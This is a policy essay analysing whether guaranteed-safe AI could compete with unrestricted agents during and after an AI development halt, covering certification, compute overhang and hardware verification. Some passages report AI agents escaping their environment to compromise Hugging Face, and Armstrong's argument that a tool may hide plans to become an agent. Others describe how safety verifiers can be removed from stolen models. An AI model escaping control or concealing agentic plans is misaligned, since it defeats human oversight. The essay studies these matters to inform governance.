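In aviation, every seller has to meet the same standard. Regulators in the US and Europe accept a standard called DO-178C for software on civil aircraft. It sorts software by the worst effect a failure could have. The developer has to meet 71 objectives for planning, testing and documentation if a failure could destroy the aircraft, and none if a failure would have no effect on safety. A supplement to the standard lets developers use mathematical proof in place of some of the tests.

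Flight-control software must be certified, so a careful supplier can't lose a contract to a cheaper rival that skipped the checks. Suppliers compete over the best way to meet the standard, and buyers compare the cost of a proof with the cost of other ways to meet it. The formally verified seL4 kernel and CompCert compiler compare badly with ordinary software on cost or speed, but well with the other options for a buyer who needs certification.

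Narayanan and Kapoor write that regulators have held AI in aviation to existing safety standards instead of lowering them to speed up adoption. Regulators can do this because they have the power to penalise companies that fall short.

The value of certification depends on how good the specification is and how independent the checks are. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Their flight-control software largely did what Boeing had designed it to do, but the design let it push the nose down repeatedly in response to a single faulty sensor. The US regulator had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing. Compulsory guarantees for AI could fail in the same way if AI companies wrote and approved their own specifications.

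### What buyers can't see

When buyers can't tell which products are safe, the safe ones may disappear from the market. Suppose half the agents on sale are safe. A customer would pay $100,000 for a safe agent and $60,000 for an unsafe one, but can't tell them apart and so offers at most $80,000. If a safe agent costs $90,000 to make, its maker stops selling it. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970, using the market for used cars.

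Safety is hard to measure even for driverless cars, whose makers have to report crashes to the US government. Human drivers have different reporting rules, so Teoh and colleagues had to read descriptions of crashes and decide whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They say this method can't continue as the fleets grow.

Waymo's safety record also varies with the type of crash counted. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the institute found a reduction in all police-reportable crashes of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco. In Waymo's own data on crashes with injuries, San Francisco has the largest reduction of the three, at 90%. Both results can be correct because they cover different crashes, but a passenger could hardly be expected to reconcile them.

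Good statistics may not win people's trust either. In Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, a writer who had publicly called resistance to driverless cars an ethical failure describes sitting in a Waymo that had stopped behind a dumpster. The writer did not think of the data, and began to wonder about having overstated the earlier argument.

Buyers of AI agents have much less information. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said in September 2026 that the company had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious AI incidents, and that it was not the only company without one. OpenAI was working on a policy. Certification would help, because a customer can check for a certificate without understanding the evidence behind it.

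### Losses that nobody prices

Even a well-informed buyer has little reason to pay for the safety of strangers. A company that uses an agent for marketing loses nothing if the agent helps someone else attack a hospital's computers, unless the law makes the company or the developer pay for the damage.

The law can't make developers pay enough for the largest disasters. At $10 million per life, the value US agencies use, an accident that killed a million people would cause $10 trillion in losses. A developer worth $1 trillion could pay at most a tenth of that. In the example above, a seller that expected to pay for a tenth of the damage had no financial reason to choose the safer agent. Compulsory insurance wouldn't remove the problem, because insurers can go bankrupt too.

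Narayanan and Kapoor see the same gap, writing that a company might be so large that its eventual bankruptcy would be little consolation, because it could take civilisation down with it. They propose preventing such concentrations of power and making society more resilient. They treat the possibility of a small, obscure company causing a catastrophe as a separate problem.

AI companies doubt that the market will reward restraint. Axios reports that executives and researchers increasingly believe they can't safely slow the AI race on their own, and want governments, rivals or other institutions to impose limits on everyone. Yet New York Assemblymember Alex Bores accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory outside audits, which it would have little reason to do if it expected audits to win it customers.

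### What people buy now

People already delegate a large share of their AI work. For its Economic Index of January 2026, Anthropic classified conversations with its Claude chatbot from November 2025. Users handed over a task with little further involvement in 45% of them, and worked through it with the model in 52%. Businesses that build Claude into their own software delegate far more, with 77% of their use automated in the index's September 2025 edition.

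These figures measure delegation, which is broader than the use of agents. Someone who asks for a translation and accepts the result has delegated a task, but the model has taken no action in the world. The figures also come from one company and predate the agents of late 2026. They do show that demand for collaboration remains strong when a person is using the AI directly. Firms that have built AI into a process usually don't want a person in every exchange.

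The security incidents of 2026 tested whether customers would punish a developer for unsafe agents. That summer, OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. After a partial pause in development, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and Axios describes building AI at that point as enormously lucrative.

That suggests the incidents did not cause a general retreat from AI, though some cautious customers may have left, and demand may otherwise have grown faster. The victim in this case was another company, and OpenAI's customers were not using the agents, which were internal. Customers might react much more strongly if an agent they had bought emptied their accounts.

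### Narrow tools and general models

Some narrow tools, such as weather forecasting models, need no protection from general agents because they are better at their job. In a 2023 paper in *Science*, Google DeepMind researchers described GraphCast, a model trained on about four decades of weather records. It outperformed the leading conventional system on 90% of 1,380 measures, predicted the paths of tropical cyclones more accurately, and produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one specialised chip. The US National Hurricane Center began using a later DeepMind model in 2025.

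Weather forecasting favours a narrow tool for several reasons. The input is a large grid of temperatures, pressures and winds, which a model built for text handles poorly. Forecasters can compare every prediction with the weather a few days later, so they know which product is best. A hurricane forecaster loses little by taking a few minutes to review the output, because the forecast covers several days. Keep The Future Human points out that many of the most capable narrow systems need far less computation than the limits it proposes would allow.

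General models have displaced specialised ones in work that depends mainly on language and reasoning. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023), Microsoft researchers showed that the general model GPT-4 outperformed Med-PaLM 2, a Google language model adapted for medicine, on a standard set of medical tests. GPT-4 had carefully designed prompts but no specialised medical training. In programming, OpenAI reported in 2025 that its general model o3 had outperformed a version of an earlier model that the company had adapted for a programming olympiad.

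A narrow tool can also survive without taking any business from agents. For example, an agent that plans shipping routes can consult the best weather model. The tool's maker keeps its customers, but the agent makes the decisions and its developer may earn most of the money.

### Markets that safe systems could hold

Guaranteed-safe AI has its best prospects where a regulator already controls entry to the market and engineers can state clearly what must not happen, as with aircraft controllers, medical devices and parts of the power grid. Unrestricted agents could enter these markets only by meeting the same standard, and they would then no longer be unrestricted. Guaranteed-safe firewalls and payment controls could also sell without a legal requirement, because the buyer suffers most of the loss when they fail.

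Tool AI could keep markets where a professional must take responsibility for the result. A doctor who must sign a diagnosis or an engineer who must approve a bridge design gains less from an agent that works alone. However, the experiments on assisted work suggest that reviewers won't always improve the result. These markets would shrink if the law began to accept an AI's decision without a professional's signature. Narrow scientific tools should last as long as they remain more accurate than general models.

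Safe systems would probably lose most general office work, programming and research to unrestricted agents. Errors in this work are often easy to correct or hard to notice, no licence is required, and speed matters. These are also the markets where agents could add most to economic growth. Strict liability of the kind Aguirre proposes could lead some of these buyers to choose safe systems, particularly where one mistake can cause a large and traceable loss. It would do least to reduce the catastrophic risks that motivate a halt, because no seller could pay for the damage.

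## How would the halt itself change the contest?

A halt would give makers of safe systems several years in which no lawful rival could become much more powerful. Meanwhile, chips would get cheaper, and training methods would improve unless governments restricted research. Developers of unrestricted agents could therefore jump ahead when the halt ended. The size of that jump would depend much more on the research restrictions than on the chips.

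### What each side could build up

Under a halt like the one MIRI proposes, companies would keep selling existing models and developing narrow AI. Makers of guaranteed-safe AI could use the time to write specifications, test world models, extend proof libraries and train staff. More customers would also lower their cost per system. In the earlier example, $100 million of shared tools and specifications added $100,000 to the cost of each of 1,000 systems. Spread over 10,000 systems, it would add $10,000 to each.

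Developers of unrestricted agents would keep their unpublished ideas and the weights of their finished models (the numbers that training produces). Peter Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models fill about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk, and one government may be unable to prove to another that it has deleted every copy. Developers could therefore start from their old agents when the halt ended.

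Each side could use much of what the other built up. A toolmaker can buy the same cheap chips and build on the same old models. An agent developer can install a verified firewall or hire engineers who learned to write specifications during the halt.

Agent developers would lose practice because a halt would prevent intermediate training runs. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* notes that a training run of 10^28 FLOP would go better if the laboratory had done one of 10^27 FLOP a year earlier.

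### A ten-year halt

The overhang after a halt is roughly

gain in computing power per dollar × gain in training efficiency

where training efficiency means how little computation it takes to reach a given level of ability. Suppose chip prices fall 15% a year, as in Sytsma's growth model. After ten years the same money buys 1/0.85^10, or about 5 times, as much computing power. If training methods also improve threefold a year, they are 3^10, or about 59,000 times, as efficient. Multiplied together, the two gains come to about 300,000.

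If governments stopped all research into better training methods, the overhang would be only fivefold, whereas if they stopped only progress in chips, it would be 59,000-fold. Imperfect research restrictions would also help a lot. If secret or permitted work improved methods by 50% a year instead of 200%, the combined overhang would be about 290-fold.

A cap on the size of training runs would not slow this research much. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Peter Barnett, 2025) examined 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed about half of them with no more computation than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model. Eight H100 chips would also have been enough for about half, and MIRI's draft would allow 16 in an unmonitored cluster.

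The study probably understates how much computation the innovations required, because it counts only the experiments in the original papers and leaves out failures and later tests at full scale. The computation used to develop new innovations has also grown about 2.5-fold a year, so a fixed cap would become more of an obstacle. Even so, Barnett concludes that a halt of more than a few months would probably need some restrictions on research.

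### How fast are chips and training methods improving?

Recent estimates of both rates are higher than those in the example. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* finds that AI chip performance per dollar grew about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, which would give a 54-fold gain over ten years. But it hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market, so the three-year average is weak evidence about the next ten years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an older estimate of 30% a year, which would give a 14-fold gain over ten years.

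Estimates for training methods vary far more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an improvement of two- to sixfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates about sixfold, but its results ranged from no improvement to fiftyfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets 16-fold or 60-fold depending on how it averages the data, and forecasts about twentyfold over the following year.

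| Yearly improvement in chips and in methods | Chips, after ten years | Methods, after ten years | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices fall 15%, methods 3× | 5 | 59,000 | 300,000 |
| Epoch AI, low end (36%, 2×) | 22 | 1,000 | 22,000 |
| Epoch AI, best guess (49%, 10×) | 54 | 10 billion | 540 billion |
| Epoch AI, high end (66%, 50×) | 160 | 10^17 | 10^19 |

The last two rows can't be realistic forecasts. After ten years of tenfold annual improvement, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today would take 10^15, or about one second on a single H100. Progress would have to slow long before that. Still, in every row of the table, training methods contribute more than chips.

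Some of the measured improvement may also depend on building ever larger models, which a halt would prevent. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without particular innovations and added estimates from other papers, but could account for less than a 100-fold gain at that scale. Most of the rest seems to come from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In their experiments, a transformer needed about an eighth of the older design's computation to reach a modest level of performance, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a better one.

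If future innovations are like the transformer, researchers limited to small experiments could easily overlook them. The overhang when the halt ended would then be smaller than the table implies, but progress might be unusually fast afterward as developers tried old ideas at full scale. The evidence for this is suggestive at best, because Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate from runs of at most 10^18 FLOP to runs 100,000 times as large.

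Epoch AI suspects that much of the improvement comes from better training data, including text that larger models generate to train smaller ones. This kind of training could continue during a halt, since the larger models would still be running. It would be more likely to produce cheaper copies of existing agents than better agents, because a small model trained this way does not generally surpass the larger model it learned from.

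### What a 300,000-fold overhang would mean

A 300,000-fold gain in effective computing power would not make AI 300,000 times as capable. Ho and colleagues combined the results of 38 benchmarks into a single scale of ability and found that, approximately,

gain in ability = 0.168 × ln(gain in effective computing power)

On this scale, the leading models improved by about 0.55 points a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A 300,000-fold overhang equals 2.1 points, or just under four years of progress at that pace. The fivefold gain from chips alone equals about six months of progress, and Epoch AI's 54-fold gain equals about 15 months.

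These conversions are rough. The 0.168 figure is an average over three families of Llama models, whose values ranged from 0.12 to 0.20, and it may not hold for systems far more capable than those in the data. But the difference between six months and four years gives a fair idea of what research restrictions could achieve.

By the same formula, if a guarantee doubled the computation needed to train a system, the guaranteed-safe system would be 0.12 points behind an unrestricted agent, or about two and a half months of progress. A tenfold increase would put it about eight months behind. The overhang would not change this handicap, because both systems would gain from cheaper chips and better methods.

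A delay for verification would be a bigger problem right after a halt. Normally, a system that waits six months for approval falls half a year behind. If four years of pent-up progress arrived in the first year after the halt, on top of that year's normal progress, the same wait would put the system behind by two and a half years of normal progress.

### The overhang objection

Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* summarises a 2023 online debate among people worried about AI risk, in which overhang was a major argument against a halt. Nora Belrose argued that a realistic pause would let hardware research continue. If chips doubled in value for money every two and a half years, AI could run 16 times as fast after ten years and 256 times as fast after twenty. When the pause ended, developers would use all the hardware gains at once. Safety researchers, who had been studying only weaker models,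 would have little time to find and correct problems in the new ones.

Matthew Barnett (not the MIRI researcher) added that a longer pause would lead to a bigger jump when it ended, making governments more reluctant to end it. Both arguments focus on hardware, but better training methods would probably add far more to the overhang.

Whether developers would catch up after a pause is uncertain. AI Impacts describes two extremes. A laboratory could quickly reach the level it would have reached without the pause, or it could resume at its old pace and stay behind by the length of the pause. The outcome would probably fall somewhere between these.

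Past technologies offer little evidence of a full catch-up after a halt. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a search through several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where an outside interruption was followed by a rapid return to the old trend. The closest case was the land speed record, which hardly improved between 1939 and 1963. Jet engines, which manufacturers had developed for aircraft in the meantime, then brought two years of rapid gains, but the record didn't quite return to its old trend.

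The researcher suggests that such cases are rare because governments seldom lift a ban completely, investors and skilled staff move elsewhere, and suppliers lose a reason to improve components. These reasons apply less well to the halt discussed here, because companies would still earn money from existing models and buy chips to run them. The industry would therefore shrink much less than under a total ban. But specialists in general training methods would have to find other work, and some might join the makers of safe systems.

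### Can governments prevent a jump?

Halting chip production is one way to reduce the overhang. *We're not ready* describes an ideal global pause that would cover chip production as well as AI development. This would stop growth in the total stock of chips, which the fixed-budget calculation leaves out. In the ten-year example, though, freezing chip technology would reduce the overhang by only a factor of five. Scher and colleagues also considered dismantling existing chips and chip factories, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed for superintelligence. They decided against it so that people could keep using existing AI.

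Governments could also raise the limit on the size of training runs in steps, as AI Impacts suggests. Raising it 38% a year would spread a fivefold hardware gain over five years. Better training methods would defeat such a schedule. If methods had become 59,000 times as efficient, a developer who stayed under the old limit of 10^24 FLOP could immediately train a model that would have taken 6 × 10^28 FLOP before the halt. To cancel that gain, governments would have to lower the limit to about 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP, which 16 H100s can complete in 18 minutes. A gradual end to the halt therefore needs either strong research restrictions beforehand or limits based on what models can do.

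In the 2023 debate, an anonymous researcher at a major AI laboratory argued for a conditional pause. Development would continue until tests showed that a model had a specified dangerous ability, such as copying itself to other computers. It would resume once the developer had good evidence that the resulting harm wouldn't occur. Because the pause would start later and end with a safety demonstration, safety researchers could work with stronger models, and there would probably be less progress to catch up on afterward (a smaller "overhang"). The researcher still listed overhang among the main objections to the idea.

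Under a conditional pause, developers test a model after training it, when its weights already exist. Scher and colleagues want to stop earlier because of this weakness.

A conditional pause would give makers of guaranteed-safe AI less time without stronger competitors, but they would start with more capable models to write proofs and perhaps help with world models.

### Does a head start last?

Leads in capability are short. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models of late 2025 were within about 0.2 points of one another, or a few months of progress. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

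Leads in a market can last much longer. Harvard's Ash Center writes that the makers of new technologies often push to integrate them into existing infrastructure early because integration is hard to undo, so even a poor technology can become entrenched. During a halt, safe systems would have years to become part of hospital records, factory controls and payment networks, but so would agents already in use when the halt began.

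The cost of switching is the main thing that keeps a customer from leaving. Suppose a power company would have to spend $20 million to replace a verified control system. If a rival product saves it $1 million a year, the switch takes 20 years to pay for itself, and the company will probably stay. If a far more capable rival saves it $20 million a year, the switch pays for itself in one year. Capable agents could also do much of the switching themselves, for example by rewriting the software that connects the new system to the old equipment. If that cut the cost to $2 million, even switching to the rival that saves $1 million a year would pay for itself in two years.

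Certification gives stronger protection, because a better product can't legally enter the market until it meets the standard. Specifications written during the halt could form the basis of such standards, and the people who wrote them would know best how to meet the standards. But an agent developer could eventually seek certification too, perhaps with AI-written proofs.

A safety guarantee can also lose value as rivals improve. The proof that a firewall is secure depends on a world model that includes what an attacker can do. Even if that model was accurate for the agents of 2026, agents several years more advanced might find a kind of attack that it left out. The proof would still be mathematically correct, but it would not show that the customer was safe from the new attack.

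### The contest under each ending

If governments lifted every limit after ten years, the outcome would depend heavily on whether they had restricted research. With only a fivefold overhang, rivals would gain about six months' worth of progress, and safe systems with established customers could keep many markets while their developers updated them. With a 300,000-fold overhang, agents would quickly become so much better that most customers in office work, programming and research would have good reason to switch. Safe systems would keep the markets for aircraft controllers and medical devices longer, because ending an AI halt wouldn't repeal aviation or medical law.

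Under licensing, the makers of guaranteed-safe AI would also benefit from the overhang. They could apply cheaper chips and better methods to systems that met the standard, while unrestricted agents had no lawful market. They would compete mainly with one another, and experience with specifications and regulators would be a lasting advantage. But regulators might build their standard around the first approved products, making it hard for safer or more useful ones to replace them.

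An unplanned collapse of the halt would be the worst ending for safe systems, though an early collapse would leave a smaller overhang. After three years at the rates in the example, the overhang would be about 44-fold, equivalent to about 14 months of progress, but the safe systems would have had only those three years to mature.

The gains might also be very uneven. A country that had secretly continued its research would have methods 27 times as efficient, while one that had obeyed the agreement would have only chips that were 1.6 times as good value. The chips would already be installed in data centres, so either country could start training soon. Governments that feared falling behind would probably be among the first customers, and they would be reluctant to wait for a system to be proved safe.

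## Would safe AI make restrictions on agents easier or harder to enforce?

Safe AI would make some restrictions harder to enforce and others easier. A capable tool, or an agent with a removable safety layer, contains most of what an unrestricted agent needs, so anyone who wants to break the rules would have a good starting point. But the methods behind guaranteed-safe AI could help governments check one another's systems, control what AI chips run and protect computers from attack. These defences would make violations less rewarding, but they would not replace restrictions, because some of the worst attacks don't depend on breaking into computers.

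### From tool to agent

A tool becomes an agent when a program carries out its answers, feeds the results back to it and prompts it for the next step. The model itself can stay the same, so a lawful tool and an unlawful agent may differ only in a small extra program, which can run on an ordinary computer far from the model.

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued in *Tools want to become agents* that a tool's own advice might encourage people to turn it into an agent. If somebody asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with their resources, such as money, energy and influence, the AI is itself one of those resources, and possibly the most effective one. A plan that puts the AI in charge will then often be better than one that relies on people, and more so as the AI gets smarter. For example, if a firm spends $500,000 a year on warehouse managers and could connect the tool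 to its ordering system for $20,000, an honest answer might be to connect it.

The plan doesn't have to be so explicit. In Armstrong's account, the tool could become an agent as a side effect of something complicated, or people could consult it so often that it effectively made the decisions. A tool with badly designed preferences might even hide this part of the plan.

One commenter objected that a tool told to complete a finite task and stop would have no reason to create an agent that keeps going. The reply was that such an instruction ends the tool's own work but doesn't limit what its plan contains. Another commenter expected future tools to develop gradually from earlier ones that had never behaved this way. Defenders of the argument had only a toy example and accepted that they didn't know how far it generalised.

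The path from chat models to today's agents supports Armstrong's conclusion more than it supports the mechanism. Developers connected chat models to browsers and code editors because customers wanted the work done, and no tool had to suggest it. A third commenter foresaw this and asked how anyone would stop people from making a tool more like an agent when each small change seemed like a good idea.

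Scientist AI would be exposed to the same pressure. Its training is meant to keep it from having goals, and so from scheming to become an agent. But an owner could still turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking which of several actions is most likely to succeed and carrying out the best one. Bengio and colleagues expect people to build agents around the predictor and also use it to block dangerous steps, but someone else could leave out the blocking. A regulator would therefore have to control who held a copy and how they used it, in addition to certifying the model.

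### Safety layers that come off

Many guaranteed-safe systems would have a similar weakness. Dalrymple and colleagues would let developers build the core AI by any method, even if nobody understands it, as long as a verifier approves its output. This helps competitiveness, because a company can put a verifier around the best model available. But a thief who copied the model without the verifier would have an unrestricted agent with the same abilities and none of the verification overhead. The safety proof wouldn't apply to that agent, because it covers only the system with the verifier.

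Aguirre warns in *Keep The Future Human* that once a powerful system is available for general use and modification, people can probably remove any built-in safeguards. He therefore wants strict limits on what developers may release, like those on technical details of nuclear weapons and explosives. Limiting access can also fail, as when a Meta language model's weights leaked within a week of the company giving academic researchers access (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023, *Provably safe systems*).

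Tegmark and Omohundro prefer that developers release only the verified code extracted from a neural network and keep the network itself, which leaves less to steal. Somebody who copied a verified route planner would get only a route planner. Tegmark and Omohundro expect no loss of performance, because they think the strength of neural networks is learning, and other kinds of program can run the finished algorithm just as efficiently.

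That remains a conjecture for general AI. Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI* reports that AI writing code together with a proof of its correctness succeeds 82% of the time in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. These tasks begin with a formal specification, and nobody has turned a large language model into readable code. The developer would also still have the original network. Narrow products made this way would be easy to permit without spreading agents, but general assistants would probably keep the removable layer.

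### A limit that has to keep falling

Controls on training would become harder to enforce as training methods became more efficient. If efficiency tripled each year, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP after ten years to block the same ability.

The table shows how long today's hardware would take to reach the limit, assuming an H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second and a gaming graphics card is a tenth as fast.

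| Years of progress | Limit that blocks the same ability (FLOP) | 16 H100s | One graphics card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 2 years | 320 years |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days | 12 years |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 3 days | 16 months |
| 7 | 4.6 × 10^20 | 8 hours | 7.5 weeks |
| 10 | 1.7 × 10^19 | 18 minutes | 2 days |

In the early years, inspectors could concentrate on data centres. By the tenth year, they would have to control gaming computers, small office servers and university workstations. The limit on undeclared hardware would have to fall too. Scher and colleagues note that the largest cluster that can safely go unmonitored also shrinks by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a cap of 16 H100s would fall below a single H100 in under three years. After ten years, it would be about 270 billion operations a second, less than an ordinary phone's graphics processor can perform.

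Memory and training data would still limit what people could train at home, and progress might slow long before the tenth year. But Scher and colleagues think consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued. They doubt that governments could monitor all these computers and think it would be morally undesirable to try.

Progress can also come in jumps. One estimate is that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, nearly two years' worth of improvement at the usual rate. A similar discovery during a halt would leave the limit far too high with little warning. An approach to AI other than deep learning might need so little computation that the limit would hardly matter.

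Governments could restrict research as well as hardware. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to the relevant research, so governments could monitor it through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, and would treat an unfamiliar method as evidence of forbidden research.

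A thriving safe-AI industry would make restrictions on agents harder to enforce. It would employ many of the specialists who could build agents, and it would have a good reason to look for cheaper training methods. A technique that halved the cost of training a medical model might do the same for an agent. The industry would also use large numbers of chips, so inspectors would have more lawful activity to check.

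### Proofs that rivals can check

Guaranteed-safe AI could make restrictions easier to enforce by giving countries that distrust each other a way to agree on whether a system is safe. The governments would first agree on a specification and a world model. The developer would then supply a proof certificate, which is a complete proof that a computer can check, and each government would run its own checker. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that a checker can be as short as 300 lines, so no government would have to trust the developer or another government.

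Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with nuclear treaties, some of which were ratified largely because countries could verify that others weren't diverting nuclear activities to military use. They also expect certificates to help the public and regulators see and challenge a developer's assumptions.

One proposed example is an AI that manages a data centre and must respect legal limits on computation. A rule that no customer may exceed a certain number of operations is easy to state formally, much easier than a rule against harm. Two governments could each check a proof that the scheduling software enforces the limit.

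Inspectors would still need to confirm that the data centre was running the certified software. A certificate for a declared data centre also could not rule out a hidden one. Certificates would settle disputes about declared systems, but they would not replace intelligence work, because secret projects are among the main threats to a halt.

Governments might also hesitate to show a rival how a sensitive system works. Zero-knowledge proofs could help, because they show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest using them to control exactly what each party learns.

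### Chips that run only approved programs

Tegmark and Omohundro would build enforcement into the hardware. An AI chip would run a program only after verifying an attached proof that the program met certain rules. They call such a chip provably compliant hardware. It could make the theft described earlier useless, because a copied model would not run without its verifier.

They compare the arrangement to drug approval, except that the hardware would enforce the rules automatically. The same approach could cover DNA synthesisers, drones and chip factories. A second set of rules, also enforced by secure hardware, would govern who could change the first. Dalrymple and colleagues list simpler controls that may be feasible sooner, including chips that work only in certain places, stop after a set time or can be switched off remotely.

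Some of the parts needed for enforcement already exist. Apple and Intel sell processors with protected areas for secret keys, and other devices erase their keys when sensors detect tampering. Programmers are also getting closer to proving properties of the code that AI chips run. Fonseca reports in *Full-stack verification is the new trend* that one company is formalising the low-level language of Nvidia's chips in Lean, and that another is using AI to verify hardware designs.

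The physical protection is much less advanced. Tegmark and Omohundro want proof that a chip would detect every physically possible attack, but they list this as an unsolved problem. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Self-erasing chips also create a new danger, because somebody could deliberately trigger the erasure to disable a data centre.

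Chips already in use are another difficulty. Scher and colleagues write that if controls were delivered by software update, owners could avoid them by not installing it. The coalition they propose would begin with inspectors who have physical access to the chips, and would later develop tamper-resistant controls that allow more lawful use with fewer inspections.

Even a perfect chip could enforce only rules that somebody can specify. It could count operations or refuse to run an unapproved model. It would have more trouble distinguishing a tool from an agent, because the program that turns answers into actions might run on a separate computer, such as a laptop. A hundred questions from a person can create the same workload on the chip as a hundred questions from a program. Provably compliant hardware is therefore more promising for limiting training and keeping safety layers attached than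 for banning autonomy. If progress made dangerous training runs possible on gaming computers, controls on specialised chips would no longer be enough.

### What HACMS tested

Verified software could also make it harder for an unrestricted agent to do damage. The best test of this idea is the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how researchers rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and a Boeing helicopter, then hired professional hackers to attack them. The hackers had the design documents and source code, and six weeks for each assessment.

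| What the attackers faced | What happened |
|---|---|
| Original quadcopter and helicopter | They took control of the quadcopter in flight and reached the helicopter's flight computer |
| Rebuilt quadcopter, attacked by radio | They failed to break in |
| Both rebuilt aircraft, with the attackers already in full control of the camera software | They could destroy the camera software but could not affect the flight |
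| Rebuilt helicopter, with malware planted by an insider or a supplier | The malware could not take it outside its permitted area |

According to DARPA's *HACMS* case study, the researchers rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code and proved that the new software would discard any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials. In the second phase, they left ordinary camera software unverified and used the seL4 kernel to separate it from the flight controls. DARPA was confident enough to repeat the attack while the helicopter was flying with two test pilots aboard. The pilots noticed no difference in how it handled.

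The third row of the table matters most for AI. The attackers were in much the same position as an untrusted agent on a computer somebody else controls, and the verified kernel contained them. This is good evidence for the guaranteed-safe approach of putting a verified layer around an unverified component. But the camera software needed few connections to anything else. An office agent needs email, files and perhaps a bank account, and it could do harm through channels it is allowed to use.

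The proofs for the aircraft also covered only part of the danger. Fisher and colleagues excluded physical attacks and assumed that the hardware worked correctly. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) adds that the quadcopter's guarantee concerns badly formed messages, so the verified autopilot will still accept a valid message that harms the aircraft if the communication protocol permits one. The attackers were also people who had a few weeks, so their failure is weak evidence of how the aircraft would fare against AI much better than people at finding weaknesses.

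Success in the tests didn't lead to wide use. The quadcopter's software was free to download, but *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* reports that few people adopted the autopilot. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) attributes the limited use of formal methods to scarce expertise, unpolished tools and a large initial investment. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate of fewer than 5,000 such experts worldwide.

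### AI-written defences

AI has since removed much of the shortage of experts. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 widely tested open-source libraries. Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). By comparison, the seL4 proof took 11 person-years. It has about 480,000 lines according to Fisher and colleagues, or 200,000 according to its developers.

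The project also found an easy way to get specifications. Programmers already test these libraries by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it fails. The researchers converted these tests into formal statements automatically, according to the Russian technology site OpenNET (2026). Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes would make the program fail, and in the process found and fixed hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed.

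In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced a deeper proof for one product, the messaging app Signal. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that AI agents wrote more than three million lines of proof for the app's main cryptographic protections. The proof extends down to individual machine instructions. Tegmark had said a year earlier that his own team was working on a verified version of Signal.

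Other projects would replace dangerous code. *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) attributes up to 70% of serious security flaws to errors in how programs use memory. Rust prevents most such errors, but C does not. DARPA's *Translating All C to Rust* programme aims to automate the translation, and University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (2025) describes a $5 million award to a team that wants to prove each translation correct. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, has proposed rewriting 100 million lines of important open-source code before 2030 for $100 million. That is $1 a line, compared with $362 for seL4, though a Rust program without memory errors can still do the wrong thing.

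Systems can still be insecure even when proofs are easy to produce. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technology but points out that people mean very different things by "formally verified", and that verified systems can still contain bugs. For example, a proof that a library never crashes doesn't show that a password system admits only the right people. Owners also have to install the new software. Even if AI could produce a verified controller for a water plant in a few days, the plant might keep running the old one for another ten years.

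### Could defences replace restrictions?

Governments might be able to tolerate unrestricted agents if verified software protected everything important, but Scher and colleagues reject this as a substitute for a halt. They expect AI to produce at least one catastrophically dangerous technology that is too difficult to defend against, and suggest biological weapons as a possible example. Verified software would not stop a pathogen from spreading, and an attacker may need to release it only once, whereas defenders have to detect it, develop a treatment and protect whole populations.

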